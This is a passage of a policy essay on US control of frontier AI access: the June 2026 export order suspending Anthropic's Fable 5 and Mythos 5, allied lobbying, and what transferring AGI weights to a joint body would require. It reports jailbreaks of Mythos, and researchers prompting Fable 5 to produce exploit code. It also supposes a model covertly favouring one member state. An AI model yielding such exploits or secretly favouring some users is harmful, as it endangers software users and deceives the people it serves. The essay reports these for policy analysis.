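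By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export program, three times as many as it expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the department said it had chosen the first 33 packages and would accept applications for specific foreign sales from November 30, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). But the program may be weak evidence of Washington's willingness to share. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration not to use it merely to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

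The government was also willing to let companies sell chips to its main rival. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved licenses to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to records released by a House committee (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", so China may not have received them. In one respect, a chip is a bigger concession than an account with an AI company, because the buyer can train its own models on it and keep using it after relations worsen.

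### Japan joins the Genesis Mission

On June 4, 2026, Japan became the first international partner in the Genesis Mission. Each government plans to invest $500 million over five years. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes 11 joint teams from 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese research institutions. Their fields include fusion, quantum information, biotechnology and robot-run laboratories. The teams can use both the department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

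Japan and the United States are sharing researchers, laboratories and computing time. They do not jointly own a frontier model, and the Department of Energy had none to offer. Within this scope the partnership is unusually equal, since both sides pay the same amount and each contributes equipment the other can use, as on the space station.

Japan's new status did not protect its citizens from the order that came eight days later.

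### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the company would need a license to provide either model to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone but kept its older models running.

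An administration official explained the government's reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another company had claimed that it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning get around its safeguards, and officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

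Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that the flaw was narrow. It later tested several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling a model over such a flaw would set a standard that stopped nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law by Congress.

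Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in these tests. It also trained a new safeguard during the dispute, so it evidently thought there was something to fix. But it reported that the government's own testers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some people saw the export order as further punishment of Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Punishment cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

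| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Customers worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| July 1 | Customers worldwide | Approved US organizations, with talks about adding others |

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

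### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs a license for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these powers to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

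The weakest part of the government's case was treating access as an export. When someone in London sends a question to a model in Virginia, the answer crosses the Atlantic but the weights stay in Virginia. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers did not think it already had it.

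Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for treating access to a model as an export. Users can ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation, so access might eventually give away the technology. But people can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, and under the rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was new and uncertain.

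An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls. Members of Congress also questioned the Commerce Department in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export control chief, told lawmakers that letters imposing such controls do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. A foreign government that relied on a State Department promise of access could therefore lose that access through a letter the State Department never approved.

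### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of that, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" because the United States was trying to make the models safe for users everywhere. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026) reproduces the Post's story.

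Both sources were anonymous, but later events were consistent with what they said. The first exemptions went to American organizations, and Fable 5 came back for all countries at once. The official's logic also fits a government that was worried about safety, since a dangerous flaw would still be there for British users. A government that mainly wanted leverage could have offered Britain an exemption in exchange for something, but the reports of the British request do not mention such an offer.

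The exemptions of June 26 are harder to reconcile with that reasoning. Lutnick's second letter covered "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A British engineer at an approved American power company could then use Mythos 5, but the British government could not.

The allies tried to get onto the list. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in mid-June, officials discussed a plan to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). President Emmanuel Macron led talks on the idea with other leaders and the heads of AI companies (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). But the head of the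 French company Mistral, who attended the leaders' lunch, said that nobody had raised the suspension "head-on" (Politico, *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). In early July the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on a few models rather than blaming Washington. "We will have done something wrong if we just accept this," he said in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He urged countries to build more of their own and diversify. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and its AI minister called AI capability the central question for national security. These positions resemble Europe's decision to build Galileo even though GPS was free and improving.

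### Leverage that nobody used

Europe makes equipment that American chip production needs, but it did not publicly threaten to withhold it. In late June, while Washington was still blocking allies' access to frontier models, the European Union and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan, describes the White House as blocking that access while signing supply deals with allies.

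The June controls were a poor test of that leverage, however. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, customers could still use older models, and the controls lasted 18 days, so no government would have risked a trade war over them. If the same order had covered a system that ran a country's hospitals and air defenses, the allies would have had far more reason to retaliate, but they might have been less able to do so without the system.

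Domestic opposition may have mattered more. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe signed a letter asking the government to drop the controls, saying they made it harder to find and fix software flaws. Because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, the order hurt both, much as the Pentagon's deliberate GPS errors had. This accidentally protected foreigners, since Americans had reason to object too. Once a company can verify nationality, it can obey a similar order by closing only its foreign accounts, and the government will face fewer complaints from American users.

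In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) called for options between those two extremes. Foreign customers would benefit if the US government could restrict one dangerous capability of a model and leave the rest running.

### Who gets the newest models

The government kept some control over access after June. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described a shift toward "ad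 hoc government control".

In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary in name only. Two months later, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without access to the text, allies could hardly plan around it.

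American policy on giving Britain early access to AI models changed quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. At some point the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. It had dropped that request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on The Telegraph. The administration could make the request again.

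The government was more willing to export chips. In November the Commerce Department (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Partnership" that would let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American semiconductors. The department now uses "super intelligence" for American AI exports in general, as the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) shows, so the name does not mean that Qatar will share a superintelligent system.

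Qatar would have the chips on its own territory, where Washington could not disable them by closing an account, but American rules would still limit who could use them. On November 15 the department issued a rule to stop restricted users from evading export controls by renting advanced chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

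### A government share in AI companies

The US government could not transfer ownership of AGI to other countries while private investors owned it. In 2026 Americans began to debate whether the government should own part of the leading companies. Trump talked about taking stakes, OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 percent, and a bill in Congress proposed transferring a 50 percent stake to a US fund. Kahn reported that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. At that price, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $48 billion and a 50 percent stake about $480 billion.

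Foreigners hardly figure in this debate, which is about how to divide the gains between the companies' owners and the American public. Foreign investors could even lose out. If a company's owners gave half its shares to an American fund, each contributing in proportion to their holdings, a Norwegian fund's 2 percent stake would fall to 1 percent.

A large government stake could still make a later transfer easier. MacAskill's draft treaty gives the United States 52 percent of the joint organization, close to the half that the bill proposed. An American fund that owned half of a company could sell or give some of its shares to allied governments. But the stake could also give future presidents another reason to keep AGI, because American voters would come to expect the dividends.

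Foreigners can already invest in some of these companies, and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the June order. But even a foreign government that owned a tenth of Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5 that month, on the same evening as every other customer.

### What China and the United Nations proposed

China made a competing offer in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to keep AI from belonging only to a few countries and companies, and he promised to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. He did not offer other countries votes over China's own frontier training.

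Chinese companies have in practice given other countries AI models they can keep, which American policy has not done. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2.7, the model that Anthropic used for comparison in June. A government with enough computers can run its own copy, and Beijing cannot take that copy back. The best American models are stronger, but foreign customers use them on American terms, so a cautious health ministry might reasonably prefer a weaker model that nobody else can switch off.

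Two proposals in November 2026 dealt with safety rather than ownership. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but they set no common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. Neither proposal would give a country access to a frontier model, though shared warnings could help a partner judge whether the leading country was citing safety honestly.

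### Access to products and access to the frontier

A country that can buy every AI product on the market may still be well behind the frontier. Fable 5 customers got the same underlying model as the Glasswing partners, but with its most dangerous abilities blocked. The gap has since grown. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees doubted the companies could ever release them safely.

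An agreement that promised partners only the models on general sale would leave them out of the most important work, because companies could use an unreleased model to design its successor, and partners might not know that the model existed. For a promise of access to mean much, partners would need the right to learn about internal models, and perhaps to test them. Britain's institute has come closest to this, but its early access depended on a request that Washington made and then withdrew.

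### From Fable 5 to AGI

The United States never promised to share AGI during these 18 months, so its conduct cannot show whether it would keep such a promise. The record also covers only one administration, which often changed its mind within weeks. Another president might consult allies before cutting off their access, or might refuse to restore it.

The June order is better evidence of what officials do when they think a model is dangerous and have no agreement with anyone. They stopped foreign access within hours and treated Britain the same as every other country. With AGI, officials would have stronger security reasons to cut off foreign access, and they might need their allies less. Trump already thought the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", as he told Axios in June, although Amodei put the lead over China at no more than a year.

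The government's explanation would also be more convincing if the United States had stopped using the model it called too dangerous to share. Lutnick's order left Anthropic free to keep serving Americans, even though an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one. The government may simply have used the only law available, since export controls cover foreigners and the June executive order on testing was voluntary. Partners in an AGI project could ask for a rule that any safety suspension also apply to the leader's own users, so that the leader would bear part of the burden of every delay.

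## What a transfer would require in practice

The commerce secretary cut foreigners off from two commercial AI models with a single letter in June 2026, but giving foreigners a secret government model would take much longer. Suppose the United States has built AGI in a classified national project, and the president wants to keep a promise to hand it to a joint body with eight allies. An engineer who right away gave a British colleague an encrypted drive containing the weights could still go to prison.

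### Four layers of permission

Classification would be the first obstacle to a transfer. A 2009 executive order signed by President Obama lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release would harm national security. The order usually wouldn't cover a model that a company built with its own money, but it would cover one built for the government. If the training data included Top Secret intelligence reports, officials would probably treat the weights as Top Secret too. The president could declassify the weights without asking Congress, but that would lift the secrecy rules for everyone, including countries outside the international project.

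The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons data secret regardless of the president's order. A project's model might learn from such data while helping to certify weapon components, which is one of the Genesis Mission's challenges. Sharing that model could then require a formal agreement submitted to Congress, like the 1958 agreement with Britain.

The US government can also keep information secret and share it only with chosen partners. Under its National Disclosure Policy, which covers classified military information, officials ask whether sharing would serve American policy, what the United States would gain, and whether the other country would protect the information as well as the United States does. A committee drawn mainly from the State Department, the Pentagon and the armed services rules on exceptions. The recipient normally promises not to pass anything on without American consent.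 That condition suits a deal with Britain alone, but a joint body is meant to let nine countries use the same information.

Export controls apply even to unclassified technology. The State Department licenses weapons and related technical information under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Under both systems, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which is how the June order reached Anthropic's own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies, warned that foreign staff might also use a restricted model indirectly, through office software that sends it requests. ITAR treats international organizations as foreign persons,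 so giving the drive to the joint body could be an export even if the body's office were in the same building.

The United States has no settled rule for exporting model weights. The Biden administration issued one for the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind it. A new rule with an exception for the joint body would be harder to reverse quickly than an export license.

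The British colleague would also need a clearance. The United States generally grants clearances only to its own citizens, and the limited authorization available to foreigners goes no higher than Secret. Engineers from partner countries could work on a Top Secret model only if the US government accepted their own governments' clearances.

### How long AUKUS took

Australia, Britain and the United States already shared some of their most sensitive intelligence when they announced AUKUS, a pact to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop other military technology together. Their companies still needed American licenses for most military technology.

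| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | The three governments announce AUKUS |
| December 2023 | Congress authorizes an exemption from arms licensing |
| April 2024 | The Commerce Department eases its dual-use rules for Australia and Britain |
| September 1, 2024 | The arms exemption takes effect under an interim rule |
| December 30, 2025 | The State Department publishes the final rule |

The dual-use changes came first, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana (2024). The exemption in the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) took effect two weeks before the pact's third anniversary.

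The exemption also has a list of exclusions. In the draft that National Law Review described, the list covered missile technology, including cruise missiles and some drones, and the government later narrowed that entry without removing it. According to the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final rule also excludes some anti-tamper technology, certain classified equipment for attacking satellites, and technical data in the category that covers submarines, the best-known part of the pact. One public comment on the interim rule objected that this would disrupt AUKUS, and the department replied that it needed to keep reviewing such exports.

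Over three months, about 18 percent of license requests for Australia and Britain would have fallen outside the exemption. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, so the exclusions now cause little delay, but they still allow the US government to refuse a license.

More than 700 Australian and British organizations had enrolled in the AUKUS export-control exemption by the end of 2025. A British company would still need American permission to pass an item on to Japan. Congress left Canada out of the exemption, although Canada has an older one. Each AUKUS government keeps its own list of exclusions, and the State Department says the three lists will never match perfectly, so a joint body with nine members might have to work around nine lists.

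The three governments moved much faster on the submarines' reactors. In November 2021 they signed an agreement to exchange naval nuclear propulsion information, and it took effect the following February. It covered one subject, whereas the exemption had to work for hundreds of companies and thousands of products. A treaty about a single AGI project could cover the weights as quickly as the reactor agreement covered propulsion, but the project's suppliers would probably have to wait longer for a broader exemption.

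### What the joint body would have to receive

| Item | Likely holder | What blocks its release | What would lift the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The project, in a guarded data center | Classification, disclosure policy, export controls | A decision to disclose, with a license or exemption |
| Training code and data | The project, its contractors and the data's owners | The same rules, plus licenses and privacy law | Each owner's consent, or a version trained without the data |
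| Research know-how | A few hundred researchers | Secrecy agreements and export controls | Clearances for the partners and permission to teach them |
| Data centers and power | The government, cloud companies and utilities | Federal property law and existing contracts | A treaty or act of Congress, and new leases |
| Staff | Agencies and contractors | Employment terms and clearances | Loans of staff, or better job offers |
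| Contracts and patents | Contractors, with rights for the government | Terms that cover only the US government | New terms, ideally from the start |
| Liabilities | The government and its contractors | Immunity, and limits on federal spending promises | A claims fund that Congress has paid for |

Restrictions on the training data could delay the transfer of the weights. If a publisher had licensed its archive only to an American company, the license would not cover a joint body. If Britain had contributed secret intercepts, it would have to agree before Germany received a model that might repeat them. The project could avoid these restrictions by training a second version without the restricted material. Doing so at the last minute would be expensive, because it might mean repeating much of the training run. It would cost less if the project had added the secret material only at the end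 of training and saved a copy of the model just before adding it.

Know-how is harder to transfer than a file, and harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes it as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An ally given only the weights could run the model but would struggle to train the next one. American researchers could teach the ally's engineers, but they would need permission. The State Department says it regulates such help, even when no technical data changes hands, partly to control where American expertise goes.

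Transferring federally owned buildings would need a different kind of approval, because the Constitution gives Congress power over federal property. A federal appeals court ruled in 1978 that a treaty could also transfer such property, which let the United States hand over the Panama Canal Zone without a separate vote in the House. If a cloud company owned the data center, the joint body would need a lease. In either case, it would need a contract with the local utility.

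Agencies can lend their employees to international organizations for up to five years, and the president can extend that by three. But nobody can order a contractor's researchers to move, and they would be the hardest to replace. The joint body would have to match what private AI companies pay.

Contractors usually keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The government gets a free license, but it cannot transfer that license. The simplest remedy is to name a future joint body in the project's contracts from the start, before the contractors have patents to bargain with.

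Liability is the issue negotiators could most easily overlook. Suppose the model erases a hospital's records in Osaka a month after the transfer because of a flaw introduced in training two years earlier. American law bars most suits against the U.S. government over injuries abroad. The joint body might claim immunity, and the contractor might answer that it had followed government specifications. The charter would need to say who pays for flaws that date from before the transfer. Washington could not simply promise to cover them, because agencies may not commit money Congress has not approved.

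### An international body on American soil

The joint body would probably keep some of its computers in the United States, where it would need protection from American courts and police. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the president grant such protection by executive order to organizations that the United States has joined under a treaty or an act of Congress. The order protects their property and archives from searches. But a later president can limit or revoke the protection by another order, so partners should want the main terms in a treaty.

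The act also protects less than it once seemed to. In 2019 the Supreme Court allowed Indian villagers to sue the World Bank's International Finance Corporation over a power plant it had financed. The court held that international organizations have the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity does not cover many commercial activities, so a body that sold access to AGI could expect lawsuits.

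The United Nations has a stronger arrangement in New York. American law generally applies inside its headquarters, but American officials need the secretary-general's consent to enter and enforce it. The United States still controls who enters the country, however. In 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. An AGI body could not move a data center as easily, so its host agreement should guarantee visas for inspectors and staff, a supply of electricity, and the right to take a copy of the weights out of the country if the agreement ends.

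### Guarding the model in several countries

The usual yardstick for security dates from 2024. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of protection for weights by the attackers that each could probably stop:

1. Amateurs
2. Professionals making opportunistic attacks
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders
4. Routine operations by the leading state hackers
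5. Those states' top-priority operations

RAND focused on the weights because they combine everything that goes into a model, and because a thief could use them cheaply. It estimated that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

Attackers have since gained better tools. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, AI agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks on their own, and Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used test of hacking skill. Defenses have lagged, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3. It describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorized users used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release.

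No AGI project should expect to reach level 5 quickly. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has since proposed a national effort to get there (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). In May 2025, Thiergart described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who hoped to make level 5 possible for American labs within three years (*Security*). The group's first standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), claims only that level 5 "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. The group, which calls itself the SL5 Task Force, is aiming for 2028 or 2029 and has started with buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. It wants labs to be able to turn on the full protections within six months of deciding to.

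Sharing custody of the weights would make them harder to protect. The standard's *Security Architecture* confines each "weight enclave", the sealed area that holds the weights, to a single facility, so every partner with a usable copy would need its own enclave. If thieves had a 2 percent chance of getting into any given site each year, a project with one site would run about a 10 percent risk of losing its weights over five years. With nine equally secure sites and independent attempts, the risk would be about 60 percent. In practice, some sites would be weaker than others, and thieves would target the weakest. Splitting the weights among the members would protect a stored copy but not one in daily use.

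Attackers could also obtain secrets through people. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even weak attackers could often do this. The study's main remedy is to limit how many people know the whole method, and its highest security levels might also restrict researchers' travel and communication. But each partner would want some of its own experts to know the whole method, and those experts would be in contact with their families and ministries when they returned home.

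Admitting a rival would change the security problem. Level 5 is meant to stop countries like China, but a Chinese engineer at the joint body would already have authorized access to the site. MacAskill's draft charter would therefore let China buy shares without giving it any part of the weights. The joint body could also let Chinese officials use the model through accounts and visit its sites under escort. If China did receive a full copy, theft of that model would matter less, and the other members would worry more about know-how that could help China build a better one in secret. China would worry that the Americans had tampered with its copy.

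### Proving what the project has

A partner that receives a file needs to know that the file contains the real system. This is fairly easy to check if partners hold the weights. Each partner computes a short digital fingerprint of its file, and the fingerprints should match one another and the one that inspectors took from the project's own machines.

Partners that use the model through accounts need another way to check which model they are using. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) described a prototype called FlashProve. The provider commits to a particular model, then produces a cryptographic proof that a given answer came from it, without revealing the weights. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as the answer. But partners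 could test a random sample. Checking one answer in a thousand would add 7 to 9.5 percent to the cost of the answers. If the leader had secretly used a weaker model for one answer in 20, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 50 from that model.

Such a proof would not show whether the leader had a better model somewhere else. To find that out, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the computing power that the project and its contractors had used, interview staff, and read plans for future training. Barnett and Scher's list of roughly 400 research questions that need better answers includes how to measure the American lead.

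METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried a limited version of this at Anthropic in 2026 to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than 11 weeks there, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test results, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

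Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of its reasoning. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they depended on hidden evidence.

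A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on AI research and development at the company. Anthropic refused in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chairman replied the same day that lawmakers could read the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

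Anthropic had given METR access voluntarily and had no treaty obligation to the British committee. But a national project would have the same reason for secrecy, and the evidence that best proves how far ahead it is may also be what a competitor would most want to see. The outsiders' access did make a difference. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

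METR's experience also shows what partners should put in a treaty. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Partners would depend on that kind of check to find a hidden model, so the leader should have no right to cancel it. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized the redactions, and one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Inspectors would have less reason to fear losing access, and less to gain from pleasing the leader, if they had a guaranteed right of entry and the partners chose and paid them.

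These inspectors could read everything on site but report only the answers to questions agreed in advance, such as whether the project had a more capable model than the one it had shared. They would still leave knowing some of the project's secrets. The charter could bar them from other AI work for two years, by which time much of what they knew would be out of date. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, methods two years newer would need an eighth as much computing power for the same result.

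Partners would also want to know that the model served them all equally. Inspectors could send it the same requests in the names of different members and compare the answers. This would catch routine favoritism, but a model might favor one country only in a rare crisis that no tester had thought to simulate. The model's training records would help, though inspectors who read them would learn more about the project's methods.

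### A sample timetable

Much of this work could begin years before a transfer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a government project plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI, and set up a separate team to develop ways to verify international agreements. The timetable below assumes the transfer is due on January 1, 2030. Its durations are rough guesses that draw on AUKUS for the export rules, the SL5 Task Force's plans for the guarded sites, and METR's visit for the inspection.

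| Step | Possible before 2030? | Finished without preparation | Finished with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a version without restricted data | Yes | July 2030 | Ready |
| Clear the partners' staff | Yes | January 2031 | Ready |
| Ratify the charter, host agreement and claims rules | Yes | July 2031 | Ready |
| Change the disclosure and export rules | Yes | January 2033 | Ready |
| Build guarded sites in partner countries | Mostly | January 2033 | July 2030 |
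| Inspect the project and the sites | No | April 2033 | October 2030 |
| Hand over the weights | No | April 2033 | October 2030 |

Preparation would cut the wait from 39 months to nine. The inspection cannot happen early, because partners need to know what the project has at the time of the transfer.

The leader could pull much further ahead during the longer wait. Suppose it starts nine months ahead of its partners, measured in months of progress at the 2024–25 pace. If it improves at twice that pace while they stay at it, its lead would be 18 months by October 2030 and four years by April 2033. That probably exaggerates the difference, since METR found that progress across all developers had sped up by a factor of 1.4. If the partners improved at that faster rate, the lead would be about 14 months in October 2030 and 32 months in April 2033.

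Progress on long tasks suggests a larger change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reported that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, it would grow sixfold in nine months and more than 2,000-fold in 39, though nobody can be confident that the trend would last that long. If a partner was due a model in 2030 but received it in 2033, the model would be nearly obsolete.

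Most of the difference between the two schedules comes from the export rules and the guarded sites. Only Washington can change its export rules, but partner governments could start building the sites on their own territory without waiting for an American promise.
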